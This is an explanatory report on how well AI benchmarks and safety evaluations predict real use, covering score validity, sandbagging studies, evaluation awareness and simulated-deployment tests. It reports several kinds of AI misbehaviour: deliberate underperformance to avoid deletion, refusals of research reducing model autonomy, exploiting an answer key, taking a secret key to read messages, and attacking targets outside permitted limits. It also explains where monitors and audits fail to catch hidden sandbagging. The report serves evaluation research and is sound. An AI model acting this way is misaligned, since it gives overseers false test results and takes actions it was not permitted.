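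An average score can hide a model's weakness in a subject with few questions. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right would average 84% across both subjects. A model with the opposite scores would average 56%, although a chemical company should prefer it.

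*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. An examiner would not expect a competent accountant to fail because the client's name had changed. Evaluators cannot assume the same of a model, so they have to include such variations in the test.

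### The same test in a different hospital

Even a sound, broad test can mislead a client whose cases differ from those in the test. This problem, called distribution shift, affects conventional software as well as language models. Hospitals learned about it from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which patients have or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, said in an interview with Penn LDI, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that a vendor's good performance reports do not guarantee good performance with a hospital's own patients.

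Some of the change can come from the mix of patients alone, as Bayes' rule implies. If a program raises an alarm for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, two-thirds of its alarms are correct in a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, but only 14% are correct in a ward where 2% have it. Nurses in the second ward would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even though the program is as accurate there as in the first ward, both for patients with sepsis and for those without it.

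A hospital that knows its own proportions can allow for this shift in advance by reweighting the test results, as Li and colleagues do. Reweighting cannot correct for changes in the 80% or the 10%, which could occur if the hospital's doctors record symptoms differently or order blood tests later. To find out whether those figures had changed, the hospital would have to run the program on its own patients. A result can also go out of date in the hospital that produced it, as new drugs arrive and the local population changes.

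Bergman says that recent trials show a substantial overlap between the core thinking in primary care and what medical AI systems do well. He still calls local validation "nonnegotiable", and the licensing scheme he proposes with two colleagues would add a supervised period in the clinic after the written examinations.

Human specialists also face cases unlike those they trained on. A doctor trained in a city hospital may be slow to recognise a farm worker's pesticide poisoning. But she can tell that the case is unfamiliar and phone a colleague, and her training probably included doing so. An agent may do the same, but a client would want this tested on cases outside the agent's knowledge.

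### How well tests predict other tests

The best evidence that models' test scores predict anything comes from attempts to replace expensive tests with cheap ones. Agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through long tasks, are slow to run. At the cost per task that *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $600. *PACE* tested whether 100 short questions could predict the result for less than a hundredth of the cost.

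Researchers started with 14 recent models and 19 cheap benchmarks, which covered skills such as following instructions, planning and writing short programs. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they chose 100 questions from the cheap ones that stronger agents tended to get right and weaker agents tended to get wrong, with some preference for questions that captured broad differences between models. They then fitted a weighted sum of the answers to the agentic scores. To check the forecast, they left out one model, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for all 14 models.

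The predictions missed the true scores by 3.8 percentage points on average. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.74, and a version that compared two models at a time picked the better one in 84% of pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.1 points, but the correlation was lower, at 0.61, probably because the models' scores were close together.

PACE's correlation of 0.74 is much higher than the 0.42 for structured interviews, but the interview figure measures how well interviews predict supervisors' ratings of people's actual work, while PACE predicts scores on other benchmarks. Those benchmarks have self-contained tasks and automatic marking, and one of the four is the benchmark in which OpenAI found faulty tests. PACE supports the claim that models which do well on cheap tests also do well on expensive ones. It does not test whether those models then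 do well for clients.

Many of the questions PACE selected also look unrelated to the skill they are meant to predict. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair code from written descriptions, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models best, because most of those models could already handle the simple programming questions. A licensing board would struggle to justify testing electricians on visual puzzles, even if the scores predicted good wiring. The prediction could also fail if a developer trained a model specifically on the kinds of image questions PACE selected.

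Kearns suggests that apparently unrelated tests predict one another because larger language models tend to be better at almost everything. He analysed results from a public leaderboard with the methods psychologists use to find abilities behind test scores, and the dominant "ability" appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading scores in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but a teacher cannot use it to identify which pupils in one class need help.

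A client choosing between two models of similar size is in much the same position as that teacher. Kearns built a statistical model that estimates several separate abilities, partly from an AI model's size, and uses them to predict scores while allowing for measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than an existing method that ignores this error. This suggests that scores contain some information about particular skills once size is accounted for, although his evidence, like PACE's, consists entirely of benchmark results.

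PACE may also be less accurate for a truly new model than these results suggest. The 14 models include close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or GPT-5.2 and its programming version. When the researchers left one out, its close relative usually remained among the 13 they used to choose the questions. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a different design or training method, and recommend updating the set of models regularly. A developer can use PACE to decide which of its models to evaluate fully, where a mistake costs a few hundred dollars. A hospital or law firm that relied on the forecast instead of a full evaluation would take a much larger risk.

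## Can a model or its developer hide what the model can do?

A low score on a dangerous skill can clear a model for release, so the model or its developer may have a reason to keep the score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

### Who gains from a low score

The idea of sandbagging entered AI research mainly through *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij and colleagues (2024). According to *AI sandbagging w Inspect*, an account of a later replication, they saw that both developers and AI systems could have incentives to understate what a system can do. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) explains that a model with goals of its own might underplay its dangerous abilities so that evaluators don't retrain or withdraw it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), adds that careless training can cause hidden underperformance by accident,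 for example when a developer tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and succeeds only superficially.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is easy, and repeating the test thousands of times won't expose a model that does it in every run. Faking a high score is hard once evaluators have dealt with cheating and leaked questions, because an agent that can't keep books can't balance a ledger. Sandbagging is therefore a much bigger threat to tests meant to show that a model isn't dangerous than to tests that qualify it for a job.

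Even open refusals can change whether a model passes a test meant to clear it for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical difficulties of making biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. Counting all of those as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are visible, whereas deliberate wrong answers would have looked like ignorance.

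Professional examinations were not designed to detect people who hide their ability. Candidates seldom gain by failing, so examiners look for people whose marks are too high, such as impostors and candidates with hidden notes. Psychologists do check for deliberate failure, because someone claiming compensation for a brain injury can gain by failing a memory test. One of their checks uses questions with two possible answers. A person who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets only 15 out of 50 right has probably recognised the correct answers and avoided them, because guessing produces a score that low only about once in 300 attempts.

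Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this check, which looks for scores significantly below chance, on three small language models told to underperform on ten-option questions. Guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, and the third mostly switched to options in the middle of the list. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, the first two scored 3% or less in some subjects, so they were able to avoid correct answers. The check rarely flags honest people, but it often misses people who are faking. It would also miss a model that aimed for a mediocre score instead of a very low one.

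### The Volkswagen precedent

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

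More laboratory tests would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars met the standard in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Observing a model in real use is less useful for detecting dangerous capabilities, because by the time someone sees it helping to build a weapon, the harm may already have happened.

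Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though it had regulators watching it and a valuable reputation to protect, so an AI developer might do something similar. There appears to be no public case of a developer training a model to fail a dangerous-capability test so that it could be released. Such a fraud might be harder to prove than Volkswagen's, because investigators could search the cars' code for the rule that detected the test, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to be sure of finding such a rule.

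### Underperformance on request

In most experiments on sandbagging, researchers start by telling the model to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the right answers under other instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a general knowledge test and then asked the models to aim for lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and at following instructions were more susceptible, as might be expected, since the request to score badly was itself an instruction.

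OpenAI tested whether it could catch this kind of underperformance. It told GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model then monitored their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

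Catching one answer in ten might still expose a model that fails dozens of questions on purpose, provided the monitor rarely flags honest mistakes. However, the first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the questions about dangerous knowledge, even when nobody had told the models to hide it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

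These experiments test whether a model can sandbag, not whether it tends to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly notes that its evidence comes largely from tests where the company told Astra to evade monitoring. When OpenAI asked Astra to sandbag and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra did not hide what it was doing, and the monitor caught about as much as before.

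### Underperformance without instruction

There is less evidence that models sandbag when nobody has told them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers had not asked for a low score, but they had given the model both a goal and a reason to sandbag.

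O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that they would delete high-scoring models. o3 worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself or given it any other goal that a low score would serve. This is probably the clearest example of uninstructed sandbagging, but the note gave o3 an unusually direct reason to fail, so the result is weak evidence about how often a model would underperform on an ordinary test.

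*Scheming research* summarises Apollo Research's tests of new models before release. In April 2025 Apollo reported that o3 and o4-mini sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, when doing so furthered their goals. That September it found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 sandbagged at low rates, comparable to two earlier OpenAI models. These findings don't establish a trend, because the models came from different companies and Apollo's tests changed over time.

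An online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes another possible case. According to *Section 4b*, the model found the answers to a prediction task, used them to train unfairly accurate programs, and then submitted a less accurate one "so as to appear less suspicious". The model was hiding that it had cheated, which is only loosely related to concealing a dangerous skill. Among its findings, *Section 4a* lists no instances of sandbagging. More recently, the publication Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks. His suspicion is informed, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

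None of these cases showed a model hiding a dangerous ability in a routine clearing test. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers often discovered the known cases by reading reasoning in which the model stated its plan. They would be much less likely to notice a model that sandbagged without writing down its plan.

### Five models and two teams

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an auditing game to test how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A secret trigger raised these two models' scores on that test by at least ten percentage points, which showed that they still had the ability. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them.

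The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses. Of the two sandbaggers, Cedar underperformed on many of the tests and Oak only on the hacking exercises. The red team gave some models odd but harmless habits, so that the blue team could not identify the sandbaggers just by looking for strange behaviour.

The blue team had three or four people and far more access than an ordinary customer. It had the weights of all five models and could compare each with a small reference model that it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for all the benign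 models, and give clear evidence for its accusations.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
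| Yew | Benign, a small model that appeared larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three benign models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but changed its mind about Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly. The rules probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence, but not to choose the wrong models.

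In both phases, a pass from the team was evidence against the model. Counting a probability of sandbagging of 50% or less as a pass, the team passed none of the three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers in the first phase, so s/f was 0. In the second phase it passed one of the three benign models (s = 0.33) and one of the two sandbaggers (f = 0.5), so s/f was about 0.67. By Bayes' rule, a pass counts against a model whenever s/f is below 1. Five models are too few to estimate the accuracy of such an audit, but the result is bad enough to rule out relying on one without further proof that it works.

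The first phase failed mainly because harmless models also behaved suspiciously. An AI agent that read transcripts for the blue team accused Baobab of aiming for average results, partly because its accuracy on the science questions was 49.9%. Yew was essentially a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger, the team expected more from it and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. Cedar's mistakes, however, looked like those of a genuinely weaker model.

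Prompts were not much better at separating the two groups. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but some benign models improved as much as the sandbaggers or more, even in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did better. They gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the correct signal.

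In an easier trial game, the red team had made only a token effort, and the blue team did much better. It caught one sandbagger, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign models. Checks like these may therefore catch a model that sandbags clumsily, but a developer that wanted to deceive a certifier would presumably make a serious effort.

After the main game, Taylor and colleagues tried more techniques, knowing which models were sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the study covered ten methods in total. None of the later techniques would clearly have won the game for the blue team.

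### Bringing out hidden ability by training

The most successful method was to train the model on the test itself. For each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly, then measured the suspect model's score again. A single demonstration is too little to teach a model much science or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

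Training raised Cedar's scores most on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and always above the scores that the secret trigger produced. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have revealed the sandbagging. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking score. Evaluators therefore have to suspect which skill a model is hiding before they can expose this kind of selective sandbagging.

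The same method also improved some benign models. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it. The trusted reference model gained ten points on some reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

These false positives matter less to a certifier checking whether a model is dangerous than to a regulator that wants to punish a developer for sandbagging. The certifier needs to know how dangerous the model could be, and the score after training is a better guide to that than the score before, whether or not anyone hid anything. The score after training may overestimate the hidden ability, since Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its secret trigger. The regulator would need much stronger evidence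 than an improved score.

Training a copy is also more useful for ruling out dangerous skills than for confirming professional ones, because the trained copy is no longer the certified version. A low score on a weapons test is good evidence that the original lacks the skill too. But a client who hires the original for bookkeeping may get worse work than the copy's high score suggests.

Success with two artificial sandbaggers doesn't guarantee success with a real one. The red team built both from the same Llama model and trained them directly to underperform. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might perform well during training and resume sandbagging afterwards. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, have no single correct demonstration to train on. Evaluators could instead reward good attempts, but only if the model sometimes made one.

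A newer study on training models not to sandbag has similar limits, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The study also used short tasks and models deliberately made to sandbag, and its method works only if the model cannot tell training from real use.

### What outside evaluators can get access to

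To repeat the blue team's most successful test, a certifier needs the model's weights, or at least a way to train the model on the certifier's own examples. A customer's account that only sends prompts and receives answers isn't enough, even with permission to read the chain of thought, although reading it helps to catch a model that writes down its plans.

Outside evaluators often get much less access than the blue team had. O'Brien writes that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. He recommends that developers give evaluators secure access to models' internal activity, along with information about the models' training data and the developers' own test results.

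Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 had limited time and an incomplete view of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave Apollo three days, with visible chains of thought for two of them. Because Astra often recognised that it was being tested, Apollo considered this too short for low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence either way. Apollo had not been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought at all. AISI also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent. The service AISI used often left out summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

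Giving evaluators as much time as the blue team had would do little to expose a model like Cedar if they could not also train it. The blue team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, which four people working eight-hour days could fit into two days.

Developers have good reasons to guard their weights, which are valuable, and dangerous if stolen. As a compromise, the certifier could choose the demonstrations and the developer could run the training on its own computers. The certifier would still need a way to verify that the developer had trained and tested the same model it sells.

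## Does good behaviour in a test predict good behaviour in use?

A propensity evaluation helps a client only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the test. Most learner drivers keep to the speed limit while an examiner sits beside them, so the examiner learns little about how fast they drive alone. Evaluators usually don't tell an AI agent that it is being tested, but it may work this out from an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If it then behaves better than it would at work, a clean test record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave for the client.

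### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Suppose the bookkeeping agent receives a ledger that does not balance. It may notice that the transactions look invented and write in its reasoning that this is probably a test. It may also report the gap because it suspects a test, although it would have hidden the gap from a real manager. The test misleads the client only if the agent's suspicion changes its behaviour. That change is the hardest part to observe, and researchers have more often measured whether models detect tests and whether they mention them.

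*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. It showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the person making the request seemed to need the output. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

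These scores probably overstate what a model would notice without being asked, though they could be too low if a model hid its suspicions. Some of what looks like detection of a test may also be a reaction to another model's writing style. In a separate experiment, all six models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

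Evaluators often check whether a model is aware of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it, but this can give the wrong answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two successive Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

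Examining a model's internal activity does not yet solve this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a signal in the internal activity of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The correlation between the signal's strength and what a model wrote about being tested stayed below 0.19. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was taking a test, and to keep that belief out of its reasoning. They used the sign as the known answer when checking three families of methods for reading internal activity, and none recovered it reliably. The sign appeared on nearly all questions from some knowledge tests but on almost none of the agent tasks, so the experiment is less informative about agents.

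The best-known evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study, covert behaviour became more common when the experimenters suppressed models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. Because the experimenters altered the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be. They also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

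Other researchers have found weaker effects. Donnelly and colleagues mention a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and another in which the direction of the effect differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models. It found that detection measurably affected safety, but the six measures were barely correlated, so an evaluator cannot use a single awareness score to correct a test result.

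A model that recognises a simulation may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. It may also exploit a test it recognises. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions that required web research, guessed that they came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

### What evaluators can still conclude

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the client will accept no more than 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model fails a standard it appeared to meet. They also prove that an average score across both conditions cannot reveal the differential, however many runs are averaged. A model that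 always misbehaves in one condition and never in the other can have the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

A failure is therefore easier to interpret than a clean record. If the bookkeeping agent invents an entry in a test, it is capable of doing so, whatever it believed about the test. The client of an agent that never invents one still has to find out whether it would behave the same way with a real ledger.

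An agent's ability to recognise tests also weakens the earlier argument that an agent without memory of previous rounds must behave well in every test to reach the real task. That argument does not require perfectly realistic tests. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of recognising each test scenario, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it fails to. It has only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 scenarios without misbehaving. But a more cautious agent might misbehave only when it was almost certain that the work was real, so 30 ambiguous scenarios would not reveal how it would behave in use.

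### AISI's simulated research assistant

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety if employed as research assistants at an AI company. They tried to build a setting that the models would not recognise as a simulation. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

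The researchers started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the replies from software the tested model calls. Petri's simulations were often unconvincing, for instance because the evaluator invented tools that were suspiciously useful for misbehaving. The researchers therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and the way it manages context. The resulting simulation made it look as if the tested model was working in a version of Claude Code inside Anthropic.

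The researchers varied four features of each scenario. The research had either an ordinary purpose, such as improving a model's mathematics, or one the assistant might object to, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. The task might be to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system. The research concerned either the assistant itself or another model, and the assistant worked either alone or with a user. It could sabotage the project by doing its part badly, for example by writing training examples that would leave the other model's behaviour unchanged.

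A language model that graded the transcripts flagged a small share as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and judged all of those to be false alarms, mainly because the assistant had reasonably justified a choice that was not the best one. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce models' autonomy. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. An open refusal is inconvenient, but a client can see it and give the work to someone else. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the test, when a researcher asked it to help format the study's scenario descriptions. This is only an anecdote, but in this case the model behaved the same way in real work as in the simulation.

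To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. The most accurate model, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the simulated transcript came from a sabotage scenario instead, the models usually identified it. Their stated reasons were often that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes unusually high.

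The simulated office was therefore convincing, but the sensitive task made the model suspect a test. Souly and colleagues reply that the same task might also raise suspicion in real use, in which case the simulation would still be a fair guide. Their reply fails if details of a real workplace, such as years of consistent files, would persuade the model that the task was real.

Some models also said, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 12.7% when it did not. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. They also left GPT-5 out of the realism comparisons, so the near-chance result covers only the three Claude models.

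Souly and colleagues call their findings initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage research. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or in response to a trigger they did not test. They used a limited set of scenarios and did not test other routes to harm, such as tampering with training data. Their findings are evidence against careless or habitual sabotage by these models, but only weak evidence about a model that waits until it is unlikely to be caught.

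### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers test a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier model, rather than on invented scenarios. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. Because the users wrote their messages for their own purposes, little in them suggests to the model that it is being tested.

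When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as evaluations about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). It gave that label to at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six groups of conventional evaluations. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. After each release, they could compare the predicted rates with the rates in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the results.

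The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, which is the 92% accuracy mentioned earlier. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult conversations from the past, got 7 right (54%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Its accuracy on large changes was 84% when the researchers included kinds of misbehaviour that the existing tests did not cover.

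A simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average accuracy was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so the old figures were good predictions. The simulation was more useful for large changes, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a certifier cannot count on the 92%.

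The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is limited evidence that the predictions were accurate, because when some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others, even a crude forecast will put most of them in roughly the right order.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even with such errors, simulation can apparently reveal new faults. An audit of simulated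 conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

Like any test of limited size, it can also miss rare faults. Because the requests come from users of an older model, they may not include the new kinds of work people will give a more capable one.

An outside certifier also lacks recent conversations, which only the developer has. The researchers tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. A certifier could use the public data for a rough independent check, but the researchers tested this on chat, not on agents working with tools.

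### Why tool use is harder to simulate

A chatbot's next reply depends mainly on the conversation so far, but an agent's next step also depends on files, accounts and servers outside the conversation. If the old bookkeeping agent opened the March invoices and the new one requests April's, the record of the old agent's work does not contain them. Evaluators would have to reconstruct the client's files as they were that day, then apply any changes the new agent had made since it started.

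Testers could connect the new agent to the client's live systems instead of simulated ones, but then it might delete records or leak private information during the test, which are the harms the test is supposed to predict. Simulation is also difficult because a single piece of work can involve hundreds of tool calls, and one implausible reply from a simulated tool may send the agent in the wrong direction or reveal the simulation.

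OpenAI's researchers used another language model to write the missing replies. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what random guessing would produce.

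The simulation was somewhat less convincing when OpenAI used it to test GPT-6 Astra before release, fooling the judge 42.6% of the time. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. If the same rate held elsewhere, a firm giving Astra 1,000 tasks a week would see one severe case about every 11 days.

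Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had expressed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement. However, the filter excludes only tasks where the awareness appeared in a model's written reasoning, which can be an incomplete record, as it was with Opus 4.6.

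### Release decisions in autumn 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the results of several new propensity tests. One followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developers. In this test, evaluators gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

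Six days later, OpenAI added caveats to the system card, the document that reports these results, saying that an absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

AISI's results for the same model illustrate the first caveat. AISI simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack something it had not been asked to attack,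 but the rate was zero in OpenAI's test and as high as 12% in AISI's, so a client who saw only one of these results would have a very incomplete picture.

Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, the 12% overstates the danger in real use. However, AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. An agent that behaves badly only when it thinks its environment is simulated can therefore still cause harm in real use.

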